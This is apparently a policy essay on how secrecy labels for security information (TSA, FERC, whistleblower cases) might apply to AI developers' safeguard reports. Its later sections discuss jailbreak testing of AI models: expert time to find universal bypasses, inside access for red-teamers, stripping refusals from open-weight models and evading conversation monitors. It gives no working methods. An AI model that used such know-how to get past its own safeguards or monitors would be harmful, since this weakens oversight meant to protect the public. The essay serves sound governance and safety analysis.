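In July 2014 John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) a draft audit of its computer systems at New York's JFK airport. In October, TSA's SSI Office marked passages as Sensitive Security Information (SSI). Roth appealed twice to the head of TSA, but the head of the SSI Office answered in January 2015 and upheld the office's own decision. Reason's *Inspector General Pissed Over TSA Censorship of Critical Report* (2015) quotes a letter in which Roth complained about this.

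The law bars an inspector general from publishing sensitive security information (SSI), so DHS Inspector General John Roth released the redacted audit with his office's public protest, *IG Protests TSA's Edits of Audit Report* (2015). Most of the security gaps in the audit were poor climate control in computer rooms and missing fire protection, according to Nextgov's *TSA and Inspectors Tussle Over Redactions in JFK Tech Audit* (2015). TSA insisted that the withheld material was too sensitive to release.

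Roth had already published similar findings about the airports in Dallas and Atlanta, and nobody is known to have used those findings in an attack. In 2016, TSA marked six passages in another of his reports as SSI, though all six repeated facts from his earlier public reports. Roth wrote that he could "only conclude that TSA is abusing its stewardship of the SSI program", according to MeriTalk.

The House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), a joint report by Republican and Democratic staff, includes former SSI Office staff's accounts of how such decisions were made. In October 2009, news organisations asked for a video of Congressman Jason Chaffetz at an airport checkpoint. The SSI Office found nothing sensitive in it, but senior officials overruled the office and blurred the part that showed a pat-down because the head of airport security operations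 had concerns. The office's director, Andrew Colsky, never learned what those concerns were.

Colsky also testified that TSA's leaders had pressed his office to mark embarrassing information about body scanners as SSI, although he had heard some of this second-hand. Officials sometimes made the opposite mistake and released SSI. TSA's press office posted scanner images that the SSI Office had designated as SSI, and DHS later withheld 2,000 such images from a privacy group that requested them under FOIA. TSA's former head Kip Hawley said that another release, about air marshals on a flight, had real security benefits. He may be right, but if officials lift the label when publicity suits them, it is hard to defend their use of it on bad news. The committee found that TSA had made significant improvements since the investigation began.

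### The utilities that broke the rules

Electricity companies must follow cybersecurity standards enforced by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When NERC fined a company, it published a notice with the name removed. People began sending FERC more FOIA requests for the names, and FERC staff released some names when they saw no danger to the grid.

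In August 2019, staff at FERC and NERC proposed publishing each violator's name, the standard it broke and the size of the penalty, while keeping details of the weakness restricted. *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (Troutman Energy Report, 2019) describes the planned format as a public cover letter with a non-public attachment. The industry objected strongly.

A year later the staff reversed themselves and said they would treat all information about violations of the cybersecurity standards as Critical Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) (Morgan Lewis, 2020). The public lost access even to the redacted notices. The staff reasoned that naming violators could expose vulnerable systems to further attacks. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the reversal "a complete 180" in Utility Dive.

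Publishing a utility's name and fine could help an attacker choose a target, especially if the utility hasn't fixed the weakness. FERC could have delayed releasing the names for 12 months, as TSA does with airports, instead of withholding them altogether. The names it had already released led to no known attack, although an attacker would be unlikely to reveal having used them.

### The ban on hiding embarrassment

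Congress responded to the Bayer case in October 2009 with section 561 of the homeland security appropriations act. The text came from a bill by Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia. The Senate Commerce Committee's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010) explains that he modelled it on the president's rules for classified information. Nobody may designate information as SSI in order to:

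- conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection for transport security.

The first three limits depend on the labeller's purpose. Buckner admitted his, but few executives will do the same, and a document can be both dangerous to release and embarrassing. The section set no penalty for violations and created no new body to hear complaints. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost nothing, because agencies already followed the same standards.

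The JFK dispute came five years after the ban, and the 2016 dispute came two years after that. The DHS Office of Inspector General traced complaints about SSI from the Government Accountability Office's 2005 audit to 2016. The ban may still have had some effect, since nobody can count the labels that officials decided not to apply, but it didn't give Roth a way to win.

A rule for AI would be easier to enforce if violations depended on which facts a developer withheld rather than on its motive. The rule could list facts that no security label may cover, such as how many bypasses are open, when the developer learned of each one and whether it missed a deadline.

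### Who can overrule a label

Classified information has a better appeal system than SSI. Executive Order 13526 lets authorised holders challenge a classification without retribution, and anyone can request a declassification review. Both can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments and other bodies. The National Archives office that oversees classification for the president provides staff support, a role its director described to Congress in *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (Fitzpatrick, 2014). The panel has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on, which suggests that agencies withhold too much even after a second look. However, appeals can wait for years.

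Roth had no such panel. An AI regulator that decides appeals against its own labels will repeat TSA's mistake. Five of the six cases above involved government bodies, and in several of them the label protected the regulator's reputation as much as a company's. The appeal panel for an AI scheme should therefore include people who work for neither the developer nor the regulator.

An inspector general can read restricted documents without suing or asking for a favour. Roth couldn't publish the passages he thought TSA had mislabelled, but he could tell the public that he disagreed with the labelling. This remedy depends on who holds the office. A less determined inspector might have accepted the redactions, and a president can remove inspectors general, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

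An inspector could also check labels at random instead of waiting for a dispute. If, for illustration, one label in ten were improper, an inspector who checked 20 random labels would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one improper label (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Even a small office could therefore detect widespread mislabelling, but it would probably miss a developer that mislabelled only one important fact.

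In a FOIA case, a judge can read the disputed records in private and order their release. A judge could check, for example, whether officials had good grounds to withhold the White House framework for testing AI models. But people have to know that a record exists before they can sue for it, and the residents of Erwin did not. A lawsuit also takes far longer than the 20 days they had to request a hearing.

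An expiry date on the label, like the one in the power grid's rules, is more useful to historians than to residents. A five-year limit on the uranium documents would have ended nearly five years after the hearing deadline.

### Whistleblowers

In July 2003, TSA warned its air marshals, the armed officers who travel on passenger flights, of a possible al-Qaeda hijacking plot. Soon afterwards, to save money, it cancelled their missions on flights that required an overnight stay. Robert MacLean, a marshal who thought this was dangerous and possibly illegal, told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and DHS reversed the decision, calling it a mistake. TSA fired MacLean in 2006 after learning he was the source, and then formally designated the message about the cancellations as Sensitive Security Information (SSI).

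The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a specific danger to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The Justice Department argued that this exception covered disclosures barred by the SSI rules, because Congress had told TSA to write those rules. It also argued that any other reading would let individual employees decide which security secrets to reveal.

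In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "law" in this provision means a statute, not a regulation. The SSI statute didn't itself prohibit the disclosure, because it left TSA to decide what was harmful. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a statute ordering an agency to prohibit something counts as a prohibition. Roberts accepted that disclosures could endanger the public but wrote that Congress or the president would have to fix that.

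If Congress passed an AI secrecy law that itself prohibited disclosing bypasses, a government tester who told a reporter about one would lose the protection MacLean had. That would be reasonable for an unfixed bypass (item 5), but the tester would still need somewhere to report it. The Whistleblower Protection Act offers a model, because it protects disclosures to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals, even when another law prohibits telling the public.

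That act covers only federal employees. California's Senate Bill 53 is more relevant to staff at AI companies. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish these employees for disclosures or prevent disclosures by contract. The employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the California law.

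Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and brief directors every quarter. If an employee who sues shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

The protection has three gaps that matter for the invented report. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the public. It doesn't cover contractors, so it might not protect the red-team tester who found item 5. And a bypass that helps lone attackers might fall below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk. An employee could still report a misleading public summary as a possible violation of the act. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws to the government.

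### What a developer might hide in the eight items

The table lists the most plausible excuse for withholding each item, the failure that excuse could hide, and what a reader of the public summary could notice without help.

| Item | Likely excuse | Failure it could cover | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Security | The developer ignored a likely attacker | The summary doesn't specify which attackers it covers |
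| 2. Protective layers | Trade secret | A layer was off for some users | Little, unless those users speak up |
| 3. Classifier settings | Security | Poor coverage of some languages | Tests in those languages succeed too often |
| 4. Red-team effort and results | Trade secret | Too little testing | Totals that appeared in an earlier summary are gone |
| 5. Unfixed bypass | Security | The developer knew before release | The discovery date is missing |
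| 6. Fixed bypass | Security | The fix was slow or fails | The finder's account gives different dates |
| 7. Monitoring and response time | Security | The developer saved money on monitoring | A figure is missing, but not whether it is bad |
| 8. Argument about remaining risk | Trade secret | A weak assumption carries the conclusion | The conclusion comes without reasons |

A trade-secret claim is the easiest to make because it needs no proof of harm, but the security label on item 7 would probably tempt a developer more. The lead reviewer would agree that the low monitoring coverage of business traffic should stay private, even though the same figure shows that the developer chose not to pay for more monitoring. Bayer's MIC stock was likewise both a possible target and a commercial choice the company did not want to defend.

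For item 7, the regulator should accept the label and deal with the failure separately. It can order the developer to monitor more traffic by a fixed date, and it can announce that it has ordered an improvement to an unnamed safeguard. If the developer must also publish the figure after fixing the gap, it can keep the figure secret during repairs but can't hide its earlier choice permanently.

Outsiders can best spot misuse of the label when they have something to compare. Roth could show that TSA's redactions were unjustified because he had already published the same kind of facts about Dallas. Readers of AI summaries can compare a developer's report with its last one, or with a rival's. If a developer publishes its red-team hours three times and calls them a trade secret the fourth time, the most likely explanation is that the number fell. A regulator can make these comparisons easier by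 requiring the same headings and figures in every summary, so that missing entries are obvious.

No comparison will reveal a bypass that the summary omits. If the person who found it has signed a secrecy agreement and the staff fear for their jobs, the public version could look complete and honest while the model remains open to attack.

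## How AI safeguards differ from reactors, airports and power grids

Secrecy rules for reactors are based on the assumption that attackers can't easily discover for themselves what the protected documents contain. Guards would respond before an intruder could locate the alarms by repeatedly testing the fence. Someone attacking an AI model can send a thousand requests from a laptop and see which ones get through, so a developer may be hiding details that attackers don't need.

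### When hiding a defence helps

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs considered the same problem for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher system must stay secure even if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can change it easily. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to many other systems, designing them as if the attacker already knows how they work.

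AI safeguards have no exact equivalent of a key. The classifier settings (item 3) come closest, because the developer can change them quickly. But a bypass can work for someone who knows nothing about the settings, whereas a good cipher resists everyone who lacks the key. The principle means that the developer should test the safeguards against people who know them, and shouldn't count secrecy as a layer of protection in item 8, the argument about remaining risk. It doesn't require the developer to publish the settings.

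Peter Swire, an American law professor, examined when secrecy helps in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). A pit covered with leaves, one of his examples, may catch the first attacker, but later attackers will walk around it if they hear what happened. In Swire's model, the value of hiding a defence depends on how well it works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each, how well they share what they learn, and whether defenders can change the defence between attacks.

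Secrecy suits a reactor's defences on most of these measures. Attacks are very rare, and a failed attacker is unlikely to be free to tell others what they learned. People try to get past a public AI model's safeguards all day. A failed attempt takes seconds and may still teach the attacker something, and people post what works online. Only the last measure clearly favours the AI developer, which can change a classifier on its own servers overnight.

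Swire also compared how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. If it mainly helps attackers, he favours military-style secrecy, which would suit item 3. If it mainly helps defenders, he favours openness, which would suit item 8 without its protected passages. If it helps both a lot, he favours sharing with selected defenders, which suits the unfixed bypass (item 5) because a rival's engineers could use the information to repair their own model.

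### How long expert testers need

The British testing body AISI tries to defeat safeguards and records how long its experts take. The table shows results for universal bypasses, which work across many dangerous requests.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert effort |
|---|---|---|
| First of two models released six months apart, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Second of the two | Biological | Over 7 hours |
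| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours", in every round of testing |

The first two figures come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tester only had to find and apply a publicly known bypass for the first model, but needed a new one for the second. The second bypass took about 40 times as long, but seven hours is still only one working day. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. When the report was published, AISI had found a universal bypass in every system it had tested.

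The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result, and OpenAI disclosed the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in the model's system card, a public document on its capabilities and safety. The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks, which are harder to block without also blocking legitimate security work, so they don't show that progress has stopped. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave an example of a model whose safeguards took about five hours to bypass for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

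UK AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The hours people need to find a bypass may also become a less useful measure, since AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal bypasses of the best-defended systems.

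### What inside knowledge adds

These figures show that determined experts can defeat current safeguards. Testing whether publishing item 3 would make their work much easier would require comparing similar teams with and without the settings, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expert-guided searches found about ten times as many universal bypasses as random searches in both of the models where testers found any. The study counted a bypass as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one type of misuse. The result shows that expertise is valuable in attacking models, and keeping a particular developer's settings secret doesn't remove that value.

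OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 bear more directly on whether inside access helps testers find weaknesses. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its safety policy, the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Four private testing organisations also received inside access, including the monitor's reasoning and the live feedback. OpenAI says this let the private testers "probe likely weak points far more systematically" than ordinary users could. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, and no comparable group tested the same safeguards without inside access.

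A regulator could get better evidence cheaply. Under the arrangement suggested earlier, red-team contractors test the model first without item 3 and then with it. If they recorded their hours and results in both rounds, the regulator could estimate how much the settings help. Practice would also improve the second-round results, so some teams should receive the settings from the start.

Some invented figures show why the answer matters. Suppose that knowing the settings cuts the time to find a bypass from seven hours to two. Keeping them secret adds five hours of work for each attacker, which would hardly deter a criminal group. If the settings cut the time in the same proportion for the model in the invented report, where testers spent 1,000 hours per bypass, an attacker would need about 290 hours. Secrecy would then add more than 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work.

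Secrecy adds the most security when safeguards are already strong. A developer with weak safeguards gains little security from hiding them, although disclosure would embarrass it the most.

### Faster changes and central repairs

AI safeguards change much faster than a nuclear plant's fences and cameras. OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September with new safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber bypass tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that an attacker's knowledge of a safeguard can quickly go out of date.

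This favours short periods of secrecy but also makes reviews go out of date. After AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. A public summary of that test would have had to describe the fix as unconfirmed. Continuous testing would help, and OpenAI has let AISI continuously test its biological safeguards since May 2025.

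A developer can protect every user of its own service at once, but repairing one bypass doesn't necessarily close similar ones. Central repair is therefore a weaker argument for earlier publication than it looks. OpenAI worked to block each bypass that AISI reported in GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI still expected further testing to find more like them. *AI Security Leaderboard* found a similar pattern in xAI's models. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biological bypasses that expert-guided testing had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many as Grok 4.3 or more in every other area.

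A bypass fixed in one model can also work again in a later one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes retesting Astra against bypasses from earlier testing periods. A method may therefore be unsafe to publish even if it no longer works on the current model.

### No agreed attacker

Reactor owners know which attackers they have to stop because a public NRC regulation describes them. This "design-basis threat" includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, possibly with help from an insider, and who may have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Another regulation exempts owners from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, so stopping those attacks remains the U.S. government's job.

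AI developers decide for themselves which attackers their safeguards should stop. OpenAI's threat model for cyber misuse covers mid-level states, terrorist groups and criminals, and lists three kinds of disaster to prevent, including a multi-billion-dollar theft from international banks. The invented developer plans only for lone attackers and small criminal groups. Both could call their safeguards "sufficient" but mean sufficient against very different threats.

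*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models the way the United States certifies aircraft. The regulator would set the requirements for each model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each requirement. The paper lists writing a complete, testable set of requirements among the main difficulties, so copying the aviation process would not by itself give a regulator a threat standard.

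This difference is a reason for more openness about the threat model (item 1). A citizen can read the NRC's regulation to see what a reactor must withstand, even if the plant's security plan is secret. AI has no equivalent rule, so a citizen can learn what a developer's safeguards are meant to withstand only from the developer's own threat model.

OpenAI's practice suggests how a company might decide what to publish and what to restrict. It publishes the main types of attacker and harm, but it has withheld four scenarios involving new biological threats because the details could be dangerous. It has shared those scenarios with selected outsiders, who helped it develop tests.

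### Trade secrets and scarce expertise

An AI developer could save a lot of work by copying a rival's classifier, whereas an electricity company would gain little by copying another plant's alarm layout. The same paragraph of a safeguard report can therefore be useful to both criminals and competitors, and a developer can describe a commercial worry as a security one. METR has already found a redaction labelled with the wrong reason.

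This favours more openness about how well a safeguard performs, as distinct from how the developer built it. OpenAI has published the share of dangerous examples that its GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught in a deliberately difficult test set, which was 94.8 per cent for biology and an unflattering 80.6 per cent for cybersecurity. It also described the system's two stages, a fast classifier that identifies the topic and a slower model that judges the danger. It did not publish the complete settings, which makes it hard for another developer to argue that it can't publish performance figures without revealing its design.

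Expertise in AI safeguards is also unusually concentrated. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches, and OpenAI values the knowledge they gained. Reviewers who know a company's system can start work faster, but they may depend on the company for future contracts. A regulator examining AI safeguards has fewer independent engineers to call on than the NRC has when it examines a reactor.

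*Certified Safe* treats the small number of frontier models as an advantage, because a regulator could study each one closely. Having so few models also limits how many people need item 5. But if a few specialists share a blind spot, nobody outside the group may know enough to notice. The small number of models is therefore a reason to restrict the dangerous details and to publish more of the reasoning, so that researchers without access can question the assumptions.

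### Global users and models that people can download

People living near a US reactor are subject to the law that protects its security plan, while people who use an AI model, or are harmed by criminals who use it, live all over the world. A US secrecy law could bind the developer and its American reviewers, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign website that published a leaked method for bypassing the model's safeguards.

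This strengthens the case for keeping the few most dangerous passages on the developer's systems. It also supports publishing a detailed summary, because a government in Brazil or Kenya may have no agreement with the developer and no testing institute of its own. A warning that reached only American companies would leave many of the model's customers unprepared.

Open-weight models differ even more from power stations, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have downloaded. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove these models' refusals, and that users can switch off the separate monitoring programs.

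Hiding the safeguards of a downloaded model achieves very little. Open models also limit how long secrecy can help protect a closed one. Late in 2025, AISI used outside data to put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. Once an open model can give an attacker the same help, a bypass for the closed model is of little extra use. AISI calls the time before dangerous help becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare their defences.

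### The case for keeping more secret

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says its internal safeguards report contained "information potentially useful to attackers", which it left out of the public summary. OpenAI's description of cyber misuse also suggests why that information could matter when people can probe the model.

A serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who has to find a new bypass for each exchange does more work and gets worse help. Each failed attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice the account and suspend it. Someone who learns the weak points from a report can do much of the preparation without sending the developer any requests.

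This argument is stronger than the claim that attackers could never discover the details themselves, but it depends on monitoring. In the invented report, the developer monitors only a fifth of business traffic, so many attempts through that route would go unnoticed anyway. The argument would justify keeping the exact coverage in item 7 confidential for now, and would also give the regulator a reason to insist on better coverage.

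Testers have secrets to protect too. AISI doesn't publish the details of its high-risk test tasks, to prevent misuse. Secrecy also matters because, unlike a car in a crash test, a model can be trained on published questions, so a developer could improve the score without improving the safeguards.

### The case for publishing more

Until December 2025, UK AISI had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then decided that "governments, industry, civil society, and the public need clear, evidence-based insights." The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as "designed to cut through hype and misinformation".

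AISI published how many hours of expert effort the bypasses took, but not how they worked. It also withheld the names of the two models it compared, so readers could learn about safeguards in general but couldn't choose the safer product. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results were published with the models' names, which makes them more useful both to customers and to attackers looking for an easy target. Naming models probably helps customers more, because attackers can try several models themselves.

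The US government's framework for testing frontier models, now the subject of a lawsuit, takes the opposite approach. A Semafor columnist describes critics' objection that regulators don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods, and concedes that "Keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence". The columnist still thinks the public has little to fear, because the science is so young that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private.

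The columnist's defence works for some of the test results. If a model can find flaws in software that banks use, the government has a good reason to repair them before telling everyone. The defence works less well for the test procedure. If the tests are still primitive, the public needs to know, or people may assume that a model the government has tested is safe. The government could publish what it measures, who measures it and what happens after a bad result without releasing any test questions.

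### What comparisons with other industries cover

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. None of the four mainly concerns how to share protected security documents, although some of the works on domestic regulation mention sensitive information as a difficulty.

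Hatz finds several warnings about secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that rivals will learn the key ideas behind powerful AI even under very strict security. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages an organisation's internal discussion and the trust that cooperation needs. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to withhold work on nuclear fission, with limited or ambiguous success.

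The Manhattan Project's lessons are about secrets that had to be kept for years. An open bypass may need protection for only 30 days, so the project's record is less discouraging for item 5 than it first appears. The warning about internal discussion applies better here, because if only two engineers may read item 5, the staff who write item 8 could underestimate the danger.

Hatz's main conclusion is that comparing two very different technologies can still be useful, because it can show which policies won't work. That is a fair reason to study the nuclear rules, but it doesn't show that a particular rule will work for AI. As Ord points out, we can't see from history what would have happened under a different policy.

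In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They concluded that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Systems that were weak in any of these areas had more security gaps.

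Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for AI. Government-enforced rules would give the most security and cost the industry the most. A licence to sell to federal agencies would reach only developers that want those customers, an industry certificate would probably have softer standards, and voluntary cooperation would leave each company to decide for itself. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of the four approaches exists yet in the form they describe.

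The study covers protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and compromise, which is a wider subject than safeguard reports, and it doesn't settle who should read those reports. Under its government-enforced approach, the government would run its own penetration tests, in which officials try to break in, and would publicly disclose when a company had failed to comply. A secret report would then not be the only evidence of a developer's performance. The approach also includes goals for defending against hostile states, so someone would have to write part of the missing threat standard.

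### Items that need a different answer

Three of the eight earlier decisions stay the same despite these differences. The list of protective layers (item 2) stays public, and OpenAI's description of its own layers shows that a developer can publish such a list. Item 8 stays public apart from its protected passages, and the monitoring coverage in item 7 stays restricted until the developer improves it. The other five decisions need changes.

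| Item | Earlier answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | Outline public; details under a signed agreement | The skills, money and time of the expected attackers are public; only dangerous attack scenarios are restricted |
| 3. Classifier settings | Restricted for about six months, then renewed if necessary | Restriction ends when the developer replaces the classifier, unless the old settings reveal gaps in the new one |
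| 4. Red-team effort and results | Totals public | Totals public, with a separate figure for testers who had inside knowledge |
| 5. Unfixed bypass | Temporary measure due within 14 days | Due within three days if testers needed only a few hours to find the bypass |
| 6. Fixed bypass | Method public once it no longer works on any major model | The developer also checks its next model; downloaded open-weight copies don't delay release |

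The change to item 5 follows from the testers' figures. If one expert can find a bypass in six hours, other people will probably find it within days, so keeping it secret for two weeks mostly leaves customers uninformed. The invented bypass took much longer to find, so its original deadline can stay. A regulator should still shorten that deadline if a new tester finds the same method quickly.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can usually remove its refusals without a published bypass method. The earlier concern about item 6, that publishing a method would endanger people while vulnerable open-weight copies remained in use, therefore applies mainly to companies that run an open-weight model behind their own filters. The regulator should treat such a company like any other developer and give it time to block the bypass before the method is published.
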